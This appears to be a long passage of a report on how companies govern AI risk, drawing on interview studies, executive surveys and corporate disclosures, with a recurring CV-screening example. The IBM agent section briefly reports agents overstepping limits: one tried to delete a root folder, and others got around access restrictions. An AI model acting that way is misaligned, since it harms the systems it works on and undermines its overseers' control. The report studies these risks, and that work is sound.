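Some teams have also started this work earlier in a project. A 2019 study by Passi and Barocas found that data scientists often neglected fairness when they decided what a model should predict. Several recent studies describe teams that check their training data and consider who might lose out while they are still defining the problem. At the CV vendor, someone might ask whether "resembles the people we hired before" is a sensible thing to predict before any model exists, when changing the answer would take only a few meetings.

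### Explaining a model's outputs

When a model gives someone a low score, that person, a manager or a customer may want to know why. Before 2022, staff mostly improvised an answer. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners for a 2020 study, and even though all of them were experienced in explainable AI, they often made up their own methods because their companies had no process for explaining a model's output.

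Two common tools are SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the model's inputs. Suppose the CV tool gives applicants 55 points on average but gives one woman only 40. SHAP might attribute −12 points to her career break, −6 to a short spell in her last job and +3 to her degree, for a total of −15. LIME makes many small changes to a single CV and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Either tool could alert a recruiter to the effect of the career break. But the −12 describes how the model works, and someone still has to decide whether a career break should count against an applicant.

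In recent studies, companies set explicit goals for explainability. Practitioners in Germany told Habiba and colleagues (2025) about formal requirements from regulators, clients, corporate risk managers and internal ethics policies. Many practitioners now adapt the output of SHAP or LIME to the needs of a particular audience. In healthcare and finance, explanation is an assigned task for more people, who work on it with experts in the field. UX staff and programme managers often coordinate the work.

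In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, explainability work gained support inside the company once customers showed they wanted it. Such demand can help an employer that wants to understand its CV tool, but an explanation designed for recruiters may never reach a rejected applicant.

*Responsible AI in the Software Industry* is less encouraging. It drew on interviews with 25 practitioners and found that they often addressed fairness, inclusiveness and reliability but paid less attention to transparency and accountability. Both findings can be true if explanation has become routine mainly where a client or regulator asks for it.

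### Writing things down

In the early studies, companies often had no documentation at all. Passi and Jackson's 2018 field study of a company's data science projects found that nobody had properly recorded why the team chose certain data features and metrics. Colleagues then struggled to interpret the test results or explain the model's outputs. Where staff did keep records about data, these were usually piecemeal and had little to do with fairness or transparency.

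More recent studies describe designated people who document a system throughout its life. They record its goals, how workers labelled the data, how the model performed in tests and what happened after release. Many use model cards and datasheets. Some also build internal databases of failures users reported, which help colleagues see how a system behaves in different settings.

Some employers now include good documentation in the key performance indicators they use to judge practitioners' work. This is one of the more convincing signs of change, because the volunteers of 2019 struggled to get any credit for responsible AI work in their performance reviews. However, this indicator rewards people for producing documents, not for acting on them. Teams within the same company also follow different documentation standards, nobody may know who owns a document, and models change faster than staff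 can update their documentation.

### From volunteers to job titles

Recent studies mention responsible AI engineers, data scientists, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts among the people who work on AI risk. Akbar and colleagues (2024) describe organisations replacing voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits. According to Deng and colleagues, leading firms include responsible AI criteria in purchasing and product development, so a tool must meet a risk threshold before release. Some have steering committees or oversight boards with members from several departments.

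At a well-organised CV vendor, an engineer might run the standard bias tests, and a specialist would then review the results and ask for further tests of anything doubtful. Difficult cases would go to the board, and nobody could release the tool until the right person had signed it off.

Companies tend not to follow this sequence fully. Much of the evaluation still happens just before launch or after it. Companies involve users more than they used to, but mostly through UX researchers and after the main features are final. Users can then point out faults but have little influence over what the company builds.

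Many studies also describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed, with too few designers and policy specialists, and managers often assign engineers to model development first. The jobs can be insecure, and people who cover for missing colleagues burn out. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that frequent reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the knowledge and relationships their work depended on. Staff also took a personal risk when they raised a problem, particularly if they came from a marginalised background. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research adds that ethics is hard to quantify, which makes it easy to put aside in a company organised around product launches.

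Hadley and colleagues (2024) proposed algorithm review boards modelled on the institutional review boards that oversee research on human subjects, which can block a study. Corporate AI review boards remain fairly rare, and many lack clear authority, adequate resources or a fixed place in the development process.

Specialists with little formal power can still get results by presenting a problem as something the company already cares about. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) finds that arguments from legal compliance and product quality help ethics staff make some progress, but leave them poorly placed to raise concerns that fit neither. A specialist at the CV vendor could argue that the penalty for career breaks may violate discrimination law, or that it makes the tool miss good candidates. The specialist would find it harder to win support for giving every rejected applicant a proper explanation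 if no law required one and no customer wanted to pay for it.

Dedicated teams exist mainly in large companies. At a start-up, the engineer who tests the model may also have built it and need it to sell. Vakkuri and colleagues titled their 2020 study of start-up-like software teams "This is just a prototype". That description is reasonable for a demonstration, but customers sometimes buy products that are still prototypes. One advantage of small firms is that a founder can withdraw a product quickly, without consulting a committee. If the CV vendor is a start-up and the employer is a large company, the employer's check before buying the tool may be the most serious one it gets.

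### How real is the progress?

Deng and colleagues compare studies of different people, which makes it difficult to tell how much companies have changed. Their review includes 54 papers from before 2023 and 107 from 2023 onward, so the later period had about twice as many chances to find someone with a mature routine. Some later studies also recruited specialists, who are more likely to have one. Few of the studies can show what share of companies test for bias. Publication dates are also an imprecise way to divide the periods, because a paper published in 2023 may report interviews from 2021.

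A study that returns to the same people avoids part of this problem. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) interviewed AI developers in 2020 and again in 2023 about moral ambivalence, the difficulty of deciding what to do when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses. Deng and colleagues report that the 2023 round re-interviewed the same 26 practitioners, who saw a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important, regardless of their experience with responsible AI work. Vaast counts 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023, so the 26 may be only those who took part both times.

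This is better evidence that attitudes changed than comparing different people in each round would be. But by the second round, the developers were three years further into their careers and ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. They might have noticed people talking about AI differently even if their employers were launching the same products as before.

Awareness and formal activity have probably both grown, since studies from several countries have similar findings. It is much less certain whether decisions have changed. Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles, committees and documents could become symbolic compliance. They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who studied how American companies responded to laws against discrimination. Companies professionalised their personnel departments and adopted procedures that courts came to accept as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment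 of employees had not changed. With hiring software, a court or customer might similarly be impressed by the CV vendor's ethics board and bias reports without asking whether either had ever led the vendor to change the tool.

Records of delayed launches, changed models and overruled specialists would be better evidence, but companies hold most of those records and few outsiders have seen them.

### How developers of AI agents handle risk

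Most of the reviewed studies concern older systems that sort or predict. But in *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, all from different product teams, who build AI agents for users. The agents worked in areas such as customer support, information technology and corporate services. Every participant had some experience addressing their product's risks.

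Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that most concerned them from a list of eight, and rated how relevant various risks were to their product. During the hour-long interview, they ranked five of the relevant risks and explained the order. They then drew a "bow-tie" diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce.

A bow-tie diagram has the risk at its centre, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The developer adds preventive controls between each cause and the centre to make the failure less likely, and protective controls between the centre and each consequence to limit the damage. Suppose the employer replaces its CV tool with an agent that also writes to applicants, and the risk is a mistaken rejection. One cause might be a vague instruction from a recruiter, and a preventive control would be to have the recruiter approve each message.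 One consequence might be that a good candidate takes another job, and a protective control would be to check rejections daily and contact anyone rejected by mistake. The diagram makes it easy to spot a cause or consequence that has no control.

The developers' main concerns fell into ten groups:

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 | Mistakes add up over a long task |
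| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Clients in regulated fields need a record of every step |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 | The agent passes customer data to an outside tool |
| Attacks on connected systems, or damage to them | 10 | Security staff flagged an agent for trying to delete a root folder |
| Breaking its own rules | 8 | The agent gets around limits on what it may access |
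| Results that are hard to reproduce | 8 | The agent picks different tools for similar requests |
| Unclear responsibility for actions | 8 | Several teams built parts of the same system |
| Errors that spread between components | 7 | One agent's mistake becomes another's starting point |
| Delays that add up | 4 | Each extra tool slows the response |
| Unauthorised use | 3 | An attacker takes control of the agent |

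An agent's mistakes accumulate over the steps of a task. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it will complete a ten-step task without error about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). One developer set 80% as the minimum performance for an IT agent, reasoning that below this level it was actively harming the customer's system. To reach 80% on a ten-step task, an agent would have to get each step right almost 98% of the time. Some engineers can evidently choose a pass mark when the failure is easy to count and hurts the product.

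### Which risks went unaddressed

Developers prioritized risks that threatened the product. When they explained their rankings, 14 mentioned how well the agent performed its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures after release and 11 compliance with regulations. They paid less attention to risks further from the product. Job losses and end users' privacy were not among their central concerns, although a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries had found jobs and privacy among the public's top worries about AI.

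Fourteen developers did worry about leaks of confidential or personal information, so the finding on privacy needs some care. They tended to see a leak as a security failure that would upset a client. They said less about how much information an agent needs about its users.

Lee and colleagues do not think the developers were ignorant of these wider harms. They suggest that teams look for risks mainly by checking whether the product works, sells and can go live, which leaves few points where somebody would raise job losses. The list of eight principles included human, social and environmental wellbeing, so the interview format alone is less likely to explain the omission. A developer of a customer support agent also has little control over how many support staff a client dismisses, and might reasonably think someone more senior should deal with it.

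Developers left other risks unaddressed because of the drawbacks of controls or unclear ownership. Twenty-two said that adding controls meant more engineering work, and 12 said that controls could make the agent perform worse. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from another team's component or seemed outside their job. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw that its makers did not consider a priority, so the team had to work around it. Another developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, said mistakes were intolerable because regulations applied, but also considered regulatory concerns largely the organisation's responsibility. All of this happened within one company, so the accountability horizon can begin with the next team.

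A company can have an AI ethics board without its developers knowing what the board expects of them. IBM had an internal board and company-wide governance software at the time. Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents, but nine participants said agents were too new for there to be established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities, and one reported having "zero resources available".

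### Making agents safer by making them do less

Many of the controls in the bow-tie diagrams restricted the features that made the product an agent. Fifteen developers limited its ability to adapt, such as by fixing some of its steps or responses in advance. Eight restricted the tools it could use, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One team turned its agent into a "predefined workflow".

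Lee and colleagues see a tension in companies adding autonomy to make a product more useful and then removing it to make the product safe. But removing a capability that nobody can control is also a legitimate way to manage risk, and NIST's framework includes avoiding a risk among the possible responses to it. The tension matters more if competition later leads companies to restore the autonomy before they have better controls.

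Other controls left the agent freer but were less dependable. Fourteen developers checked the agent's actions or results, often with a second AI model, and 17 worried that controls could be inconsistent. The second model can also make mistakes, and one developer said using it added "another point of failure". Another developer relied on a disclaimer and described this as "just giving up". Ten developers had trouble even assessing risks, for example because there was no agreed right answer to check the agent's work against.

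These results come from people at one large company who already had experience with risk, so developers elsewhere may overlook more. The interviewer and the three people who coded the transcripts for IBM all worked for IBM Research during the study, which could have made participants more candid or more careful. The researchers discussed the analysis with colleagues outside the company to reduce bias.

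### Keeping track of incidents elsewhere

Companies can also learn from other companies' failures, but few have a systematic way to do it. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals between January and April 2026, 31 by video and 11 in writing. People across sectors said they relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In financial services, compliance teams depended on news links that colleagues shared informally.

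Only some of the 42 participants worked in ordinary companies. Ten were consultants or advisers, seven worked in financial services and one worked at a technology firm. Many others came from universities, government and civil society. The researchers were designing a method for tracking incidents and asked whether people would find it useful, so the enthusiastic answers are weaker evidence than the descriptions of current practices.

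Mengesha and colleagues report that respondents to a follow-up questionnaire found it hardest to know which risks were growing. But of the 19 respondents from industry, ten rated this on the "easy" side of the scale and only five on the "hard" side. People in companies may be more confident than their methods justify, or some respondents may have misread the scale.

A risk manager who relies on news alerts can misjudge how often an AI system fails, because alerts show only how many incidents reporters noticed. Official US records for self-driving vehicles show 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from more than nine to fewer than six, even though the total nearly doubled.

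The opposite mistake is more likely with hiring software. A harm enters a public incident database only if someone notices it, connects it to AI, records it and reports it, and the database then picks it up. Dramatic accidents often reach a database, but slow and scattered harms seldom do. The applicant with the career break wouldn't notice the harm, because she sees only a rejection email and has no reason to suspect the ranking. Another employer considering the same tool could search the databases, find nothing about it and take that as a good sign.

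## What do companies report about themselves in surveys?

In surveys, hundreds of companies answer the same questions, so the results can show how many skip a bias test, whereas interviews can only explain why a company skips it. Several large surveys came out in 2026. They mostly find that large companies have AI policies and that only a minority think those policies work well. But the respondents are usually executives describing their own companies, and many of the sponsors sell help with AI governance, meaning the policies, roles and controls a company uses to manage its AI.

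### An average of 2.3 out of 4

McKinsey gives the companies it surveys a maturity score for how fully they have put responsible AI practices in place. The average rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery* reports that about 500 organisations answered the latest round between December 2025 and January 2026. CBOT's *The New Priority of the Agentic Age* describes the respondents as executives responsible for AI governance and risk management, which means many were assessing their own work.

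| Level | McKinsey's description | What it might mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company has developed foundational practices | A policy says that someone must test hiring tools for bias |
| 2 | It is integrating those practices into the organisation | The personnel department tests new tools but hasn't got round to old ones |
| 3 | All necessary practices are in place | Every hiring tool has an owner, a test and a pass mark |
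| 4 | Comprehensive and proactive practices are fully operational | The employer also retests after each vendor update, before anyone complains |

The average company is therefore a little past level 2. Even level 1 requires a company to have developed something, so it is unclear where one that has done nothing would fall on the scale.

Only about 30% of the organisations reached level 3 in each of strategy, governance and controls on AI agents, the last of which McKinsey tracked for the first time. Financial services did better on agents, at 41%, and came second to technology, media and telecommunications. Few technology companies have a supervisor comparable to a bank's, so supervision probably doesn't fully explain high scores.

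A rise of 0.3 could mean that 30 companies in every hundred moved up one level, or that 15 moved up two. The average also gives the step from level 1 to level 2 the same weight as the step from 3 to 4, although writing a policy is much easier than making it work everywhere. Latin America's score rose most, from 1.8 to 2.2, and Asia-Pacific, excluding China, had the highest score at 2.5. North America's score rose only from 2.1 to 2.2, which may be due to chance. If 150 North American companies answered each year and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on the change would be nearly 0.2 either way. The global rise is much less likely to be due to chance, though a different mix of companies in the two years could explain some of it.

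### How a maturity score works

In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) explain step by step how they calculated a similar maturity score. The team, from Stanford and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 1,000 companies in February and March 2024. The results predate the spread of AI agents and are now mainly of historical interest, but the method shows what such a score can miss.

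Each company gets two scores out of 100. The organisational score covers eight areas, such as risk identification, procurement and monitoring. Each question offers answers worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average. For the operational score, the respondent picks the risks relevant to the company, then reports how far the company has implemented specific measures against them. A fully operational measure earns 100 points and anything less earns none. Reuel and colleagues sort the scores into five levels. Level 2 covers 12.5 to 37.5, and level 3 covers 37.5 to 62.5.

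Suppose the employer in the CV case gives two organisational answers worth 75 points, four worth 50 and two worth 25. Its average is 50, which puts it on level 3. For the operational score, it selects privacy, security and fairness as relevant risks, and the survey lists ten measures against them. It has fully implemented three of the six measures for privacy and security and none of the four for fairness, so it scores 30, which puts it on level 2.

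If the executive filling in the form doesn't think of fairness as a relevant risk, the four fairness measures are left out of the calculation, and the employer has three of the remaining six. Its score rises to 50 and it moves up to level 3 because the executive overlooked the risk that matters most to the applicant with the career break.

The choice of companies probably raised the scores too. Reuel and colleagues accepted only top executives who knew about their company's decisions on responsible AI, left out companies with annual revenue below about $500 million, and focused on those that had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years. Companies that had never considered the subject would probably have scored lowest. The team also removed respondents who answered suspiciously fast or gave the same answer throughout, but these checks don't detect people who are too optimistic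 about their company.

### Which risks companies act on

McKinsey also asked which AI risks companies considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. The AI Index gives these results for eight of the 15 risks in the survey, among others:

| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2024 | Mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
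| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | not asked | 44% | not asked | 29% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |
| Job displacement | 20% | 16% | 12% | 11% |

Companies are paying more attention to inaccuracy and cybersecurity, and less to fairness. The developers of AI agents at IBM had similar priorities. This fits the idea that companies act on what they can measure, since a wrong answer is often easier to count than an unfair one, but it fits equally well with the idea that they act on what costs them money. The 2025 responses may also have included more companies that use AI only to write code or summarise documents, and these may have little reason to worry about fairness.

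"Actively mitigated" is also vague. An employer could give that answer after adding a disclaimer under the CV ranking or after rebuilding the tool.

When McKinsey asked about obstacles to responsible AI, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51% a year earlier. Another 48% named budgets or other resources, 41% uncertain regulation and 38% technical limitations. Only 14% cited a lack of executive support, but executives may not be reliable judges of their own support. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that companies give this work too little priority.

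### Policies that companies bypass

In September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey on the gap between AI use and oversight, covering 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. According to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said their company couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems. In the same survey, 47% said their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline, and 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects.

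Neely's last two figures could describe everyone surveyed or only the 91% of companies that were testing or using AI agents, which Neely mentions just before them. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, attributes the 47% to AI decision-makers generally. The difference is small, since 47% is about 95 people in the full sample and about 86 in the smaller group.

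More importantly, "bypassed" would cover both a company that launched a product over its security team's objections and one that let a manager skip a signature once in three years. The 47% figure is therefore not the share of projects in which companies bypass their rules, and that share could be very small.

EY also asked about assurance, meaning an audit, test or review to check that a system meets stated requirements. Among companies that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This is closer to evidence of accountability in practice than any count of policies. But a careful review of almost any software will find something, so the 92% could include many trivial faults. The number of launches that the reviews delayed or stopped would be more useful.

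The American Arbitration Association, which runs a service for settling disputes outside court, surveyed organisations on whether their AI policies work. Its press release, *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026), describes a sample of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at large US and Canadian organisations, 70% of which had revenue of at least $1 billion. According to the association's *The AI Governance Gap*, 87% had formal principles or policies for AI, but only 22% said these worked effectively, while 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

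Companies evidently keep many of these policies internal, since only 13% of the 2,972 companies in Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice* publicly align their AI strategy with a formal framework.

The leaders also reported less governance after development and testing. While 72% of organisations applied it at that stage, only 37% did so when deciding whether a system was ready to launch, 44% when monitoring it afterwards and 4% when retiring it. This is bad for an employer that buys its CV tool, because the vendor does the development and the employer's duties start at launch. Only a third of the organisations had a clear process for escalating problems with an AI system, and 42% handled them informally as they came up. Asked where governance breaks down, 57% said in defining technical requirements, which for a CV tool would include choosing a measure of bias and a pass mark.

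Companies often involve lawyers late in planning AI systems. IT staff contributed to decisions about AI governance in 80% of organisations, but legal and compliance teams did so in only 35%. A lawyer at a drug company said the digital team often got 70% of the way through planning a system before involving legal staff. The employer could therefore choose its vendor before anyone asks whether a penalty for career breaks is lawful.

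Organisations that used AI extensively did much better. Of these, 63% had a clear escalation process, compared with 3% of those that used it little, and 60% used lessons from incidents to revise their rules, compared with none. This gives some support to the view that companies learn with practice. But heavy users of AI are probably also richer and better staffed, and a single survey can't show whether any company improved over time.

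The association concludes that a shortage of resources isn't the main problem, since only 6% of respondents chose adequate resources as a factor that separates effective from ineffective governance. But 48% of McKinsey's respondents named budgets or resources as an obstacle. The two results are compatible if most companies are short of money for this work, including those with effective governance, and something else distinguishes the effective ones.

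### Who owns AI governance

Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey by the security research and advisory firm IANS and the executive recruiter Artico Search. Of the 514 chief information security officers who answered the AI questions, 15% to 19%, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance.

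In McKinsey's survey, only 5% of organisations had no department with primary responsibility for AI governance, down from 9% a year earlier. Both results could be accurate, because a department can do the work without any executive being accountable for it. The surveys also had different kinds of respondents. A McKinsey respondent who works in AI governance would be unlikely to report that no department is responsible for it.

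The owner varied with company size. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, it was most often the security chief (26%), and at those between $1 billion and $10 billion, the chief information officer (38%). At the largest companies, it was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), just ahead of the chief information officer (18%). But only 73 security chiefs from the largest companies took part, so that gap represents about three respondents.

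An executive responsible for "AI governance" isn't necessarily a risk owner for any particular system. The chief information officer may answer for the company's AI policy without ever having heard of the CV tool. Someone also has to question that executive, and a board committee could do this. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. Some of these boards may cover AI in their audit or risk committees instead.

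### From 8% to 99% with incidents

Surveys disagree most about how often AI goes wrong.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | An AI incident | 8% |
| EY, September 2026 | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| EY, 2025 | Financial losses related to AI | 99% |

The 99% figure comes from an earlier EY survey, which GRC Report describes in *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*. In that survey, 64% of companies reported losses above $1 million, and the most common risks were breaches of AI regulations, setbacks to sustainability goals and biased outputs.

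Definitions explain part of the difference. McKinsey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A company that wasted money correcting a chatbot's mistakes has suffered a loss, but perhaps not an incident under that definition. The samples also differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 99%.

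Trends among the 8% of organisations affected by incidents are especially uncertain, because 8% of 500 is only about 40 companies. The AI Index reports that the share of these organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and that the share rating their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. With a group this small, the margin of error on the 50% is about 15 points either way, before allowing for any error in the 30%.

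Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. A quarter of McKinsey's respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, although only 8% had any incidents in either year. Some may have been thinking of near misses or earlier years, and others may have assumed that having a policy reduces incidents.

### How far to trust the numbers

The usual margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* the number of respondents. For EY's 47% of 202 people, that gives about 7 points, a range of 40% to 54%. The formula assumes that every company in the group of interest had an equal chance of taking part. National statistics offices try to ensure this by drawing random samples from a register of businesses. Commercial surveys generally rely on people who have agreed to answer questions.

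Executives who agree to take a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose 30% of companies have bypassed their own AI rules, and executives at those companies are twice as likely to respond because the problem is on their minds. For every 60 responses from companies that bypassed their rules, there would be 70 from companies that did not, so the survey would give a figure of 46%. The figure would be about the same with 200 respondents or 20,000. It could equally be too low if executives with something to hide decline to take part.

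Most of the samples also leave out small companies. A start-up that sells CV software, or a family firm that buys it, would not have qualified for the surveys by EY or the American Arbitration Association. IANS included 249 security chiefs at companies with revenue under $1 billion, but a company that employs a security chief is rarely very small.

Survey sponsors have commercial interests too. EY sells services that help companies account for their AI, and advertises them in *Know Your AI* (2023). *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents EY's September survey to potential clients, and McLain leads on AI in the firm's technology risk business for the Americas. The American Arbitration Association was preparing a course on AI governance, according to BriefGlance's *AAA Signals AI Governance Implementation Lag as Benchmark Study Looms*. The association's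 survey found that 72% of organisations had sought or planned to seek outside guidance. Artico, which recruits executives, helped to produce a survey that found a new executive role emerging.

Sponsors' interests are more likely to affect which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline than to make them invent results. The accounting firm Grant Thornton, for example, surveyed nearly 1,000 US business leaders in early 2026 and reported that 78% lacked full confidence in passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. In the American Arbitration Association's survey, 22% were very confident that they could produce enough evidence of their governance decisions for a regulator, auditor or court, and 72% were somewhat confident. A sponsor could truthfully report that 94% were confident or that 78% were less than very confident. Some questions also invite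 agreement. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, but even the head of a well-run company might agree that its controls could be better.

### What executives can't see

Executives who answer surveys honestly may still not know what happens several levels below them. In EY's 2025 survey, only 12% of top executives matched the right controls to a set of AI risks, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, and executives can manage a risk well by relying on expert staff, even if they can't identify the right controls themselves. Still, the result is a reason to be less confident in what these executives say about whether their controls work.

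AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025), a survey of more than 400 governance, risk and compliance professionals, had similar results. AuditBoard sells software for this kind of work. According to Accounting Today's *For AI governance, execution lags far behind ambition*, 92% were confident that they could see how their suppliers and other outside companies used AI, but only 67% of organisations formally assessed the risks of that AI. At least a quarter must therefore have been confident without a formal assessment. They may have had other sources of information, or, like the employer that trusts its CV vendor, they may have been confident because nothing had gone wrong yet.

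Some survey questions ask executives to count AI use that people are hiding from them. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (March 2026) reported that 52% of department-level AI projects lacked formal approval or oversight. *The Velocity Paradox* notes that the figure came from 500 US technology leaders. If a recruiter pastes applications into a public chatbot without telling anyone, leaders can't include that in their estimates.

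When executives answer survey questions incorrectly, they may mostly overstate how well their company manages AI risk, because they know the policy but not, for example, that an engineer had only two days to carry it out. They could also miss good work, such as careful model testing that no policy requires. Researchers could measure the error by asking an executive and an engineer at the same company the same questions, then comparing both sets of answers with the test records.

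### Findings that survive the doubts

These errors can't easily explain the wide gap between having a policy and having one that works. In the American Arbitration Association's survey, 87% said they had a policy and 22% said it worked, and the same people answered both questions. If the sample included too many conscientious companies, both figures would probably be too high, and the gap would remain.

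Other surveys found similar numbers using different measures. A quarter of AuditBoard's respondents said they had fully implemented an AI governance programme, about 30% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reached level 3 in governance, and 22% of Grant Thornton's respondents were fully confident of passing an audit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sponsors have similar interests and mostly question similar people. Still, it makes it unlikely that most large companies have working AI governance but don't report it.

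Admissions of failure are also more believable than claims of success. An executive gains little by telling a pollster that the company broke its own rules, so EY's 47% may be too low. The exception is a respondent who hopes alarming results will help secure a bigger budget.

A survey that EY ran with Oxford Economics supports a firmer conclusion about AI agents than most surveys do. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. So at least 35% gave agents this authority without having those controls across most of their agents, though some may have had good controls on the few agents that mattered. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is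 Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* reports that 95% of organisations in Grant Thornton's survey did not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review. Yet only one in five had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure, and an executive should find it fairly easy to remember whether such a test took place.

The surveys provide less evidence about whether things are improving. In McKinsey's results, the share of organisations without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, which is consistent with the growth in formal activity that Deng and colleagues found. Policies appear to affect some projects. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by the software company OneTrust said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least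 one AI initiative. However, a delay doesn't show that a project changed before launch.

Neely suggests that companies ask themselves when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. Pollsters could ask that too, and ask which system it involved. An executive would find it hard to answer from the policy alone, and an auditor could check the answer.

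## What do companies' public documents show?

Surveys rely on what executives say privately, but anyone can read what companies write about AI in their annual reports, policies and web pages, and check it again a year later. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched such documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for risk acknowledgements, which are public statements by a company that a particular AI risk exists or is relevant. A single sentence counted, even if the company described no response to the risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that the same is true of 62% of the 1,000 largest.

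### Finding and coding the statements

The researchers ranked companies by market value in December 2025 and selected the 100 largest, plus another 100 at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. They searched each company's website, collected its latest annual report, and used AI agents to look for anything missed. A language model screened almost 14,000 search results, and a person made the final decision on each. In June 2026 the team invited companies to correct the record. Of the 173 companies their emails reached, 16 replied. The final collection had 539 documents. Of these, 223 were annual reports, and most of the rest were sustainability reports, policies, AI principles and similar material.

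Software extracted 7,085 passages that contained terms such as "machine learning" or "algorithmic bias". GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, compared each passage with the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list that merges 74 earlier frameworks. A person then reviewed the evidence for every company and every risk. A general remark about privacy counted only if the company linked it to AI.

To check the model, people independently coded 500 of the passages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, kappa was between 0.64 and 0.88 for the model and a person, and between 0.43 and 0.72 for two people. The model was therefore about as reliable as a human coder, but people evidently disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement.

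Language may be a bigger problem. The search terms were in English, so a company that discusses AI mainly in another language could appear to say nothing about it. More than half of the 200 companies are based outside the United States, including 26 in China, but the collection included only seven documents in Chinese, which a fluent reader searched by hand.

### From 200 companies to 1,000

A simple count would exaggerate how much large companies disclose, because half of the sample comes from the very top of the ranking. Saeri and colleagues corrected for this with weights. Each of the 100 largest companies counts once. Each company from the lower ranks counts nine times, because the researchers drew 100 of them from 900. Among the largest companies, 68 acknowledged a risk, as did about 35 of the others, so the estimate for the top 1,000 is:

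(68 + 9 × 35) / 1,000 = 383 / 1,000, or about 38%

Without the weights, the figure would be 103 out of 200, or 51.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 46%, and all of that uncertainty comes from the lower-ranked companies. If three more of those companies had acknowledged a risk, the estimate would have risen by almost three percentage points. The interval doesn't account for coding mistakes or for documents the search missed.

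The weights also make the figures for rare risks fragile. An estimated 0.9% of the top 1,000 acknowledged that competition might lead developers to neglect safety. That estimate is based on one company, the Dutch information services firm Wolters Kluwer, which wrote in an e-book that some vendors might be tempted to "cut corners".

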